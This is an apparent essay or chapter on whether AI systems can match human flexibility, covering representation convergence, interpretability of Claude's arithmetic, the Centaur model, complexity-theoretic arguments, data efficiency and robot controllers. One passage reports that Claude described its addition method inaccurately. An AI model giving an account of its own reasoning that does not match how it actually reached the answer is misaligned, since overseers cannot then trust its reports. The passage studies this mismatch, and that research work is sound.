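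### Do large networks see the world alike?

Artificial neural networks have no living body, and researchers can measure everything that happens inside them. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one has learned only from pictures and another only from text. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Pictures and sentences would be like those shadows, and capable networks would all learn something about the world that produces them.

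Huh and colleagues gave vision models a set of pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar representations. They did the same for the captions and counted how many of the ten matched. Language models that predicted text better had more matches with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1.

This score means that on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours were the same. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the test with 1,024 pictures. With that many pictures, two unrelated networks would share only about 0.1 of the ten neighbours by chance (10 × 10/1,023). The overlap is therefore well above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining mismatch is noise or an important difference.

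Huh and colleagues' explanation for the convergence resembles the no-shortcuts presupposition. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could represent them in many ways, but each further task rules some of these out. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that are good at many tasks. A narrow system, such as one that keeps a car in its lane, could still use a shortcut.

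If they are right, a machine as flexible as a person might develop some human-like representations without anyone copying the brain, because both would have had to represent the same world. But they also mention a less interesting explanation, that researchers often try to build systems that think like people and so may have steered them towards human-like representations.

### What the later tests found

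Gröger and colleagues found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. With a small sample of inputs, some measures make two unrelated networks look more alike only because their representations contain more numbers. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, each with its own representation. Comparing every layer of a 12-layer network with every layer of a 24-layer one gives 288 scores, and the highest will often be high by chance.

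To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled pairs produced. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure compares all the similarities across the inputs at once. The correlation between its scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, and the scores no longer rose steadily with size. For the measure based on matching neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

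So the networks increasingly agreed about which things are close together, but not about how close they are. Two people could agree on which towns are nearest to theirs and still draw very different maps of the country. Gröger and colleagues think only this local agreement is well supported.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) think the correction went too far. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, they found that correcting the best score out of many layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider wider convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, another 2026 study, adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes their disagreements hard to interpret.

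Networks may also converge for reasons other than what they learn. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models that have between 1.5 and 72 billion adjustable numbers. Untrained models, with random connection strengths, had a similarity score of 0.86, while trained ones scored only 0.61, so some of the similarity must come from the shared design. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Gröger and colleagues found that the similarity measure used can be inflated, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The result is still a good reason not to treat similar representations as evidence of similar reasoning.

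Like birds and mammals, these networks share an inheritance. Most have closely related designs, and they learned from photographs and text made by people. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about what any flexible mind must be like than agreement between unrelated systems would be. The tests also mostly use still pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored convergence in models that predict the results of actions, which matter more for planning.

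### Two ways to add 36 and 59

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers need to find out what a representation does in the system as a whole. Anthropic did this in March 2025 for the sum of 36 and 59. Its researchers built a more readable approximation of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced which parts affected the answer.

The model used two routes at once. One estimated the total at around 92. The other computed only the last digit, which must be 5 when the numbers being added end in 6 and 9. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

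When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and the model's training text presumably included many such explanations. The model had learned to do sums and to explain them from different kinds of evidence, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method.

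In Marr's terms, Claude and a schoolchild solve the same problem with different algorithms, so a network can learn from human text without copying the method the text describes. But Claude's method may not be inhuman. Many adults would notice that 59 is nearly 60, add 36 and 60, and then subtract 1, and some probably combine an estimate with the last digit much as Claude did. People are also often wrong about how they reached an answer.

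The difference in method could matter for unfamiliar sums. The rough estimate has to be within 5 of the true total, or the nearest number with the right last digit will be wrong. That is easy with two-digit numbers but much harder with ten-digit ones, while carrying works for numbers of any length. Two systems can therefore agree on every familiar problem and still differ on a new one, so comparing a machine's answers with people's is not enough to show whether it shares the causes of human behaviour.

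### Centaur, a model trained to predict people

Centaur is a large test of how much can be achieved by matching people's answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *Centaur* (2024), which was published in *Nature* in 2025. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including what each participant saw and chose. In one common type of task, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and tries to learn which pays more. The experiments cover about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices.

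Binz and colleagues started with Meta's Llama, left its existing connection strengths unchanged, and added a small number of new ones, which they trained to predict the participants' choices. The resulting model predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than the specialised models psychologists had designed for particular tasks did. It also still predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments, such as replacing a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets.

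This is impressive because the specialised models each cover only one kind of task. But when Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its input normally includes their previous choices. If somebody stays with the same slot machine 80 per cent of the time, a program can be right 80 per cent of the time by predicting that they will repeat their last choice. It needs no information about what a slot machine is or that the person wants to win.

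Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested how far Centaur relied on such regularities. They removed the descriptions of some tasks, or replaced the instructions with an order to give the same letter every time. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. The misleading order is a slightly unfair test, because the record of earlier choices showed that the person wasn't obeying it. Removing the descriptions is fairer, and Centaur's success without them suggests that part of its accuracy came from patterns in the answers rather than from understanding the task.

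*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur differently, by having it make all the choices itself. One of the tasks was reversal learning, in which the better option changes and the participant has to adapt, much as in card sorting. Centaur had trained on tasks of this general kind and predicted real participants well, but when it made the choices itself, its behaviour differed systematically from theirs. It had no real person's choices to follow, so any mistake could affect what it did next.

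Binz and colleagues also found that, after the extra training, Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did. This is more relevant than matching choices to whether the model's behavior and people's have the same causes, but it isn't conclusive. Gröger and colleagues warn that fitting a very large set of numbers can exaggerate the similarity between networks and brains.

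According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Binz and colleagues originally presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but softened the claim when they published in *Nature*. *Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur leads instead to a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable. It recommends using models like Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people, provided researchers keep checking the results against new human data. A model could be useful for that purpose even if it worked nothing like a mind.

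*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's supporters take functionalism for granted when they treat matching behaviour as evidence of human-like thought. But matching behaviour isn't enough even for a functionalist, because what happens between the question and the answer also matters. Block's table of conversations could match everything a person typed and still not meet the functionalist standard for human-like thought.

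Someone can compile a good tide table from years of measurements at a harbour without knowing that the moon causes tides. If engineers then build a barrier across the harbour mouth, the table may become useless, while a model of how the water moves could be adjusted to include the barrier. To find out whether Centaur is more like the table or the water model, researchers would need to change things known to affect people's choices, such as the rewards or how much they have to remember, and check whether Centaur's choices change as people's do.

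## What it costs to learn human-like behaviour from data

Centaur learned to predict human behaviour from more than 10 million choices, but these covered just 160 psychology experiments. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues think this approach could not capture human behaviour as a whole, because it would take an astronomical amount of time and data. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they are willing to assume that thinking is a kind of computation and that some program would therefore behave as people do, but they say the problem is finding that program.

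### Dr Ingenia's task

To prove their claim, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia must produce a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves roughly as people do.

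"Roughly" sets a very low bar. Suppose there are 16 possible behaviours and a person might show any of four of them in a given situation. A program that picked at random would choose a human behaviour 25 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. In symbols, a program A succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With a margin of 1/n² and descriptions of 100 digits, 25.01 per cent would be enough. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time either, as long as its chance of working doesn't shrink faster than this.

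The method does have to be tractable, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For a description of 100 digits, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof relies on a puzzle with no special connection to people. Someone gives you strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true.

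If Ingenia had a tractable method, you could use it to solve the puzzle. You would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, let the method learn from some of them, and test the resulting program on new ones. You would repeat this enough times that bad luck was unlikely to mislead you. If the best program did clearly better than chance, a short and accurate program must exist. If none did, such a program probably doesn't exist. But an earlier proof had shown that the puzzle is intractable, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia can't have a tractable method.

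### What the proof takes for granted

That earlier proof, in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), shows that a fast method for the puzzle would give a fast method, using some random numbers, for every problem in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proposed solution when the answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe that no such fast method exists for every problem in NP, but nobody has proved it. The theorem about Ingenia depends on this assumption.

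In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem in NP that one can picture as n switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

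This doesn't break van Rooij's theorem, which needs only the weaker assumption that some NP problems have no fast method. The new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't help with NP problems in general. Translating a problem such as planning a salesman's route into 3-SAT adds so many switches that the gain disappears.

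The refutation does matter for the word "astronomical", because a method can be intractable in the technical sense and still be usable. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps on a description of n digits would need only 1,024 steps for 100 digits. The algorithm for 3-SAT is nowhere near that fast, but we can't work out how long a problem of a particular size will take just from knowing that a method is intractable.

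The refutation may also make people a little less sure of the remaining assumption. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives the reasons its author had two years earlier for thinking that no fast method exists for NP, though neither is a proof. Many people had looked for one and failed, and a fast method for 3-SAT would work for everything else in NP, which seems too good to be true.

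The limit K on the program's length also matters. When a perfect program exists in Hirahara's hard cases, the label follows a simple rule, such as whether the digits in positions 2, 5 and 7 contain an odd number of 1s. Each example gives an equation, and ordinary algebra quickly finds a rule that fits. Writing the rule down takes about n digits, one for each position. Hirahara points out that the hard part is deciding whether a shorter program could do the same job.

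If Ingenia could use a program slightly longer than the description of one situation, these cases would be easy. Language models are much longer than any situation they receive. A similar theorem without this limit on program length might still be true, since researchers have proved that some patterns are hard to learn with a program of any practical length. But those proofs need stronger assumptions, such as that nobody can break certain codes.

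### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, has a simpler objection. He accepts that some patterns are too hard to learn, but says nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he notes that van Rooij and colleagues describe the examples as human behaviour when they introduce the problem, but their proof lets the examples follow almost any pattern. A method might therefore learn human behaviour quickly without solving the puzzle, because it could still fail on Hirahara's strings of digits.

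He shows this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", which leaves every step unchanged. The proof would then imply that no machine could feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would also imply that a machine couldn't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people mostly speak in grammatical sentences. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suited photographs, and there might be a design that suits human behaviour too. To rule this out, van Rooij and colleagues would have to describe the structure of human behaviour mathematically and prove that behaviour with that structure is hard to learn.

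One possible defence is that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including ones designed to be unpredictable. If someone encrypts messages using a secret list of random numbers, a machine given only the results can't learn to predict them. Another person couldn't either, so this seems a poor test of whether a machine is human-like. Guerzhoy claims only that it is still an open question whether human behaviour is learnable.

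His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij's group doesn't seem to have answered it in print. In a later paper, van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems "decoys" and say these systems cannot scale.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from nature. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either the common assumption about NP is wrong or something extremely unlikely happened here. This argument is weaker than Guerzhoy's original objection because evolution never had to match a set of examples, and human behaviour is whatever it happened to produce.

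The theorem also led van Rooij and colleagues to predict that existing systems fail to meet even Ingenia's low standard, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. This is hard to believe of Centaur, given how well it predicted new people's choices. Centaur may have relied on superficial patterns, but Ingenia's program is allowed to do that. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly reply that 160 experiments cover a tiny part of human life, but then it is hard to see what result would count against their prediction.

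They also describe AI systems as "off by light-years". Yet according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's internal models, with no human input, found the core of a separate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That is only one kind of human behaviour, though very few humans had managed it.

### How many words does it take?

Even if machines can learn human-like behaviour, they have so far needed far more text than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of about 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so that is about 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times what the child hears. At the child's rate, hearing that much would take about 1.5 million years.

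LeCun has objected that such comparisons leave out what children see. If a child's eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child takes in about 115 trillion bytes over the 16,000 waking hours of the first four years. That is more than the roughly 60 trillion bytes in Llama's training text, at four bytes per token. But much of what we see hardly changes from one second to the next, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason, so sight can't be the main reason people need so few words.

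The BabyLM competition tests how much a language model can learn from roughly the amount of language a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, and the organisers test its grammar and general knowledge. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. With 100 million words, it picked the grammatical sentence in about 86 per cent of pairs, close to the human rate. On a test of basic world knowledge, including physical and social relations, it scored about 58 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

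The amount of text a child encounters seems to be enough for a model to learn most of the grammar, but not to understand much of what the sentences are about. None of the 2024 entries that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models. Entries that used more computing tended to do better, so some of the progress came from doing more computation on the same text. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

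Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University went further in 2024 by training a network on the experience of one child, who had worn a head camera for a few hours a week between the ages of six and 25 months. They used 61 hours of the video, about 1 per cent of his waking life, and 37,500 things people said to him. The network learned to give a picture and words similar representations if they came from the same moment, and different ones if they did not.

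When the researchers gave the network a word such as "ball" and four frames from the video, it chose the right frame 62 per cent of the time. A model trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet managed 67 per cent. But Vong's network was right only 35 per cent of the time on clean photographs of objects it hadn't seen, where guessing would have given 25 per cent. It had learned to recognise the objects in the child's video much better than other objects of the same kind.

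The experiment shows that a network can learn some word meanings from an ordinary child's experience without special knowledge of language, but not that it could have got that experience by itself. The child decided where to look and what to pick up, and his parents talked about what he was doing.

### What evolution could have passed on

A common reply to the 150,000-fold gap is that babies don't start from nothing, so perhaps we should compare a language model's training with a child's experience plus hundreds of millions of years of natural selection.

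Most of what an adult knows must come from somewhere other than the genome, which is too small to hold it. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four chemicals, so it takes two bits to record. The total is about 775 megabytes. Llama's 405 billion connection strengths take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 1,000 times as much. Even if the genome only described the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, it would have one bit for every 16,000 of them.

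The genome is too short to list the facts about cups and faces, but it can still make a big difference by helping to build a brain that learns about them quickly, with drives that make a baby look at faces and drop cups. Evolution's role seems to have been closer to choosing a network's design and rewards than to pretraining it.

That is encouraging for people who want to build a machine that learns from less data, because it means the starting point for an efficient learner can fit into less than a gigabyte, if there is a cell to read it and a body for it to build. Finding such a starting point may still be hard. Natural selection tested countless animals over an immense period, which is far more searching than the size of the result suggests.

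### Borrowing from people with bodies

If language models learn so much from text, their flexibility may come from the people who wrote it. A model that suggests plugging a leaking ceiling with a cork may be repeating what somebody discovered while dealing with a real leak. On this view, a flexible language model is poor evidence that flexibility doesn't need a body, because the model draws on what billions of people learned through their bodies.

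This seems right about where much of the knowledge came from, and it also explains some of the gaps. People seldom write down how they move, which may be why the models in Xu's study did worst on words for movement. This also fits Schwitzgebel and Pober's point that a machine trained on human text may only resemble the people who wrote it.

But people borrow most of their knowledge too. Nearly everyone who avoids poisonous mushrooms learned about them from somebody else. Flexibility depends on whether a machine can use borrowed knowledge in situations that the people it came from never met. Nobody had written about the private ARC-AGI-3 games when Astra played them, so it had to work out the rules for itself, even if it learned how to investigate from human examples. The argument therefore suggests that somebody needed a body at some point, but not that the machine does.

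### Learning without human examples

Some machines have relied much less on human data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It had the rules but no record of human games, and it beat the strongest existing program in each game. Apart from the rules, which people invented, its knowledge of chess can't have come from human bodily experience.

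AlphaZero learned inefficiently. It played 44 million games of chess against itself, about 240 times as many as the 182,500 a person would play at ten games a day for 50 years. It also had to be trained from scratch, with a new network, for each kind of game.

Learning this way also doesn't guarantee that a program can cope with surprises. KataGo, a Go program that also learned mainly by playing itself, became stronger than any person. In 2022 researchers trained another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. That program found a way to win more than 97 per cent of the time, by getting KataGo to surround a group of stones and then surrounding KataGo's stones in turn. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. A good human player would have noticed the trick after a defeat or two, but KataGo doesn't learn between games.

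AdA, a DeepMind program, is closer to what we mean by flexibility. In 2023 its developers trained it on a huge variety of tasks in a simulated world, such as finding out which objects turn into something useful when they touch. It learned from rewards, without human examples. When given new tasks designed by people, it experimented and improved over a few attempts, about as quickly as human players did. This is good evidence that a machine can learn to adapt without imitating anybody. But AdA had a simulated body, and all its tasks took place in the same kind of world, with rules its developers had chosen.

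David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", want to extend this approach to the real world. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they argue that human data can't take machines beyond what people already know, and that good data is running out. They want agents that learn from their own actions over months or years. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep rather than from a person's opinion of its advice.

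They offer AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, as an example of what experience can add. It generated 100 million formal proofs, checking each step automatically, but it started with about 100,000 written by human mathematicians.

AlphaZero could play millions of games because each one was quick to simulate and ended with a clear result. An agent learning how best to reorganise a flooded school cannot practise on 44 million real floods. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could learn to predict the results of their actions and practise using those predictions, as people do in their heads. That would help if the predictions were good, but for now the obvious source of good predictions about floods is what people have written about them.

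### Learning on the job

People also keep learning after they start work. A new colleague who gets something wrong on Monday can usually do it better by Friday. In most language models sold in 2026, the connection strengths stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so the models learn on the job mainly by keeping and rereading a record of what has happened.

This can work very well over a short period, as it did for Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But the record gets longer every day, and the model has to find the relevant part each time. Summarising the record keeps it short but may leave out something that matters later.

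Researchers can also let a network change while it works. Some entrants in the ARC competitions briefly train their model on altered copies of each new puzzle's examples before it answers. In 2025 the developers of the coding tool Cursor made several updates a day to the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, based on which suggestions people accepted. But the model learned from all users together, so it didn't adapt to one person's job as a colleague would.

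Training a network on something new can damage what it learned earlier. Psychologists identified this problem in the 1980s and called it catastrophic interference. Developers can reduce it by mixing in old examples, but that makes each round of training take more computation. A model that changes every day is also hard to test. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist abuse.

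Written notes avoid both problems, since a developer can read them and delete the bad ones. They work best for procedures and for facts, such as a customer's preference for morning phone calls. They don't work as well for skills like riding a bicycle, which people can't learn from notes alone.

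## Flexible action in the physical world

Machines have had more trouble with skills like riding a bicycle than with many tasks that people find hard. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, and it still partly holds. A language model has now scored 100 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but Rogers writes in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* that robots still struggle with everyday chores. To match human flexibility, a machine would have to cope with unfamiliar physical settings, such as a new kitchen, as well as unfamiliar puzzles.

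### Why chores are harder than chess

Moravec's explanation, which is still the usual one, is that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sensing and moving, but perhaps only 100,000 to improve abstract reasoning. Chess feels harder than picking up a cup because our brains are badly suited to chess and we don't notice the work they do when we pick up the cup. Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument for building robots without central models starts from the same evolutionary history.

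How long ago a skill evolved doesn't predict very well how hard it is for robots, though. Animals could balance and run long before any had hands, yet robots can do backflips and still struggle to scramble eggs. Kanishka Rao, an engineer at Google DeepMind, told Rogers that a backflip requires a robot to understand its own body, while cooking eggs requires it to understand the world. Engineers can simulate a robot's legs accurately and let it practise millions of jumps, but simulating every egg, pan and spatula it might handle is much harder.

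Another explanation is a shortage of data. People have written a great deal about chess, contracts and history, but hardly anyone has recorded how much force they use to crack an egg. If this is the main reason, the paradox reflects a gap in the records more than a limit of machines, and it may be temporary, since companies can pay people to produce the missing data.

### From camera images to movements

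Many of the most general robot controllers are now vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes one that the American start-up Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026.

Suppose somebody tells a robot to clean the kitchen. One model breaks the task into smaller instructions, such as "open the fridge door". π0.7 receives the current instruction, the positions of the robot's joints and pictures from up to four cameras, two of them on the wrists. It also gets pictures from the last few seconds, which help it keep track of what has happened. Another model can supply an image of how the scene should soon look, perhaps with the gripper on the fridge handle.

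The main part of π0.7, with about four billion adjustable numbers, turns all this into an internal representation. A smaller network called the action expert uses that representation to refine random numbers, in five rounds, into 50 commands for the joints. For most of the robots, this is one second of movement. The robot follows only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new set based on newer pictures. If it knocks over the milk, the next pictures show this, and the model can change what it does.

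The main part began as Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images. It had therefore learned something about fridges and spoons before it controlled a robot, which presumably helps π0.7 follow requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". During robot training, it learns to predict tokens that represent movements, much as it once predicted words. The researchers prevent the action expert's errors from changing it directly, and they include text and pictures from the web in the training. Physical Intelligence describes this kind of training as a way to preserve what a model has learned from the internet.

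Google DeepMind also starts from a general model. The model that plans its robots' tasks, described in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), is a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Two of Ai and colleagues' experiments resemble a change of rule in card sorting. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers instead asked for seven dishes and utensils to go in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. Older models tended to stick to the familiar arrangement, but π0.7 did much better. In the other experiment, π0.7 had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after seeing only the reverse in training. It succeeded only with the help of the generated images, so some of its flexibility came from the model that produced them, which had learned from pictures and videos on the web.

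### Six unfamiliar rooms and an air fryer

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They set up 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying up and wiping spills. They report that the robot followed a high share of the instructions, well above the shares for two earlier models. The share of whole jobs it finished was lower. For example, a robot that follows each instruction correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete a series of five 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

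Across all the experiments, the success rate was often above 90 per cent on tasks from the training data, but between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The new tasks included pressing down the plunger of a coffee maker, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones.

Longer tasks required more help. When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person told it each step, such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato. The researchers then used these instructions to train the model that breaks tasks into steps. After that, the robot did the job about as well without a person's help as it had with it.

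The person's wording also mattered. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes a researcher who says that an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent after half an hour spent improving the explanation. Ma and Narayanan imagined a machine that has the ideas while a person does the physical work, but here the person had the ideas. The robot deserves credit for carrying out unfamiliar steps, but much of the flexibility was in working out those steps, which the person did.

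It is also hard to tell how new the task was. After a long search of the training data, the researchers found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from another laboratory. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks the model has never seen, and suggest that it may be recombining skills from other situations. As with the mathematical proofs, this doesn't count against calling the model flexible.

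Variety in the training data seems to help. The researchers trained one model without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first model did much worse on new tasks, although both had the same amount of data.

Even so, a robot that works in one company's tests may need preparation before it works in another company's building. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published in October, describes a service that lets developers upload data and train the company's models further for their own robots and tasks. A cook who moves to a new restaurant usually needs only a tour of the kitchen. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a November survey of the wider field, found no evidence of robots working unattended for long periods across a broad range of tasks.

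### Demonstrations and measured results

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents several video demonstrations from Google DeepMind, each showing that a robot completed a task at least once. In one, a humanoid robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a green bin on the bottom shelf of a unit. In others, a robot ties knots or seals a plastic bag.

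Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2* says the model can complete tasks it hasn't been trained on, but doesn't say how often. It gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of the delicate work the model makes possible. However, Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that in DeepMind's own measurements, the model succeeded at screwing in a bulb only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for unscrewing one. A humanoid robot picked things up from a shelf 76.3 per cent of the time, from a table 68.4 per cent and from the floor 45.7 per cent.

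More elaborate hands didn't guarantee better results. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that a two-fingered gripper succeeded at precise insertion 89.6 per cent of the time, while a five-fingered hand sealed a plastic bag 40 per cent of the time. The tasks are different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but DeepMind said that handling things with several fingers "remains challenging".

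Scores on public benchmarks are lower still. 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the leading model on the RoboDojo-Sim benchmark averaged a success rate of 36.05 per cent in December, ahead of models from Nvidia and OpenAI. On another benchmark, MolmoSpaces, Physical Intelligence's older model π0.5 scored 20.5 per cent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. A company that compressed π0.5 says its smaller version scored 30.8 per cent.

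These benchmarks appear to use simulated robots, and a model that learned from real cameras may do badly partly because the simulated images look unlike the ones it learned from. A low score is therefore a poor estimate of how the model would do in a real kitchen. But developers choose the tasks in their own tests, so their higher scores may overstate the model's ability. The best evidence would come from outsiders who choose the rooms and tasks and report every attempt.

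### One controller for many bodies

A physical skill that depends on a particular body shouldn't carry over easily to a very different one. Ai and colleagues tested this with shirt folding. They had collected most of their folding data on a pair of small, light robot arms and none on a pair of large industrial arms called UR5e, which the model π0.7 had controlled only in other tasks.

The researchers compared π0.7 with ten people who operate robots by remote control. These operators had an average of 375 hours of experience and knew the small robot well, but had never folded a shirt with the large one. They made three attempts each, without practice, and succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for π0.7. With only 30 human attempts, the operators' true success rate could plausibly be between about 63 and 90 per cent, and the paper doesn't seem to include the number of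 attempts the robot made. The result suggests that their success rates were similar, but can't show that they were equal.

It also doesn't mean the robot folds as well as a person. The operators had to use heavy arms and clumsy grippers, and would presumably have done better with their own hands. The comparison is a fair test of adapting to an unfamiliar body, because both had to adapt to one.

π0.7 didn't simply repeat the movements it had learned on the small arms. On those, people often tilted the gripper to hold the cloth against the table, but on the large arms the model gripped it from straight above, which suited their position better. In another task, the small robot had used one arm to hold a bag open and the other to put a shirt in. The model did the same job with a single large arm.

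This counts against the idea that a skill belongs to the body that learned it. But the bodies all had arms and two-fingered grippers, and people had chosen them for jobs that people do with their hands. Much of the training data also came from people operating robots, so the model learned from human know-how about shirts as well as from robot bodies. The same controller working with something like an octopus's arms would be more surprising.

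A completely new body usually requires new training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports tests of a smaller model on robots introduced only in the last stage of the model's training. With more hours of training per task, its success rate rose from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent on one robot and from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent on another. The previous version reached only 6.7 and 33.3 per cent. The report does not state the number of attempts, but the percentages are consistent with as few as 15 per measurement for the first robot and 45 for the second.

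Parada says that adapting the model to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples. That is fast for machine learning, but a person can use an unfamiliar pair of tongs reasonably well after a few tries. DeepMind also says the model is weaker on tasks unlike those in its training data and on robots with many joints. One model can therefore control many robot bodies, but for now it works best when the bodies are simple and it has some experience with each.

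### What fingertips can feel

Brooks, who has built robots for decades, thinks the current approach won't give humanoid robots skilled hands. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticised plans by the companies Figure and Tesla to train robots mainly on videos of people using their hands. Videos show how hands move, but leave out the forces and what the fingers feel.

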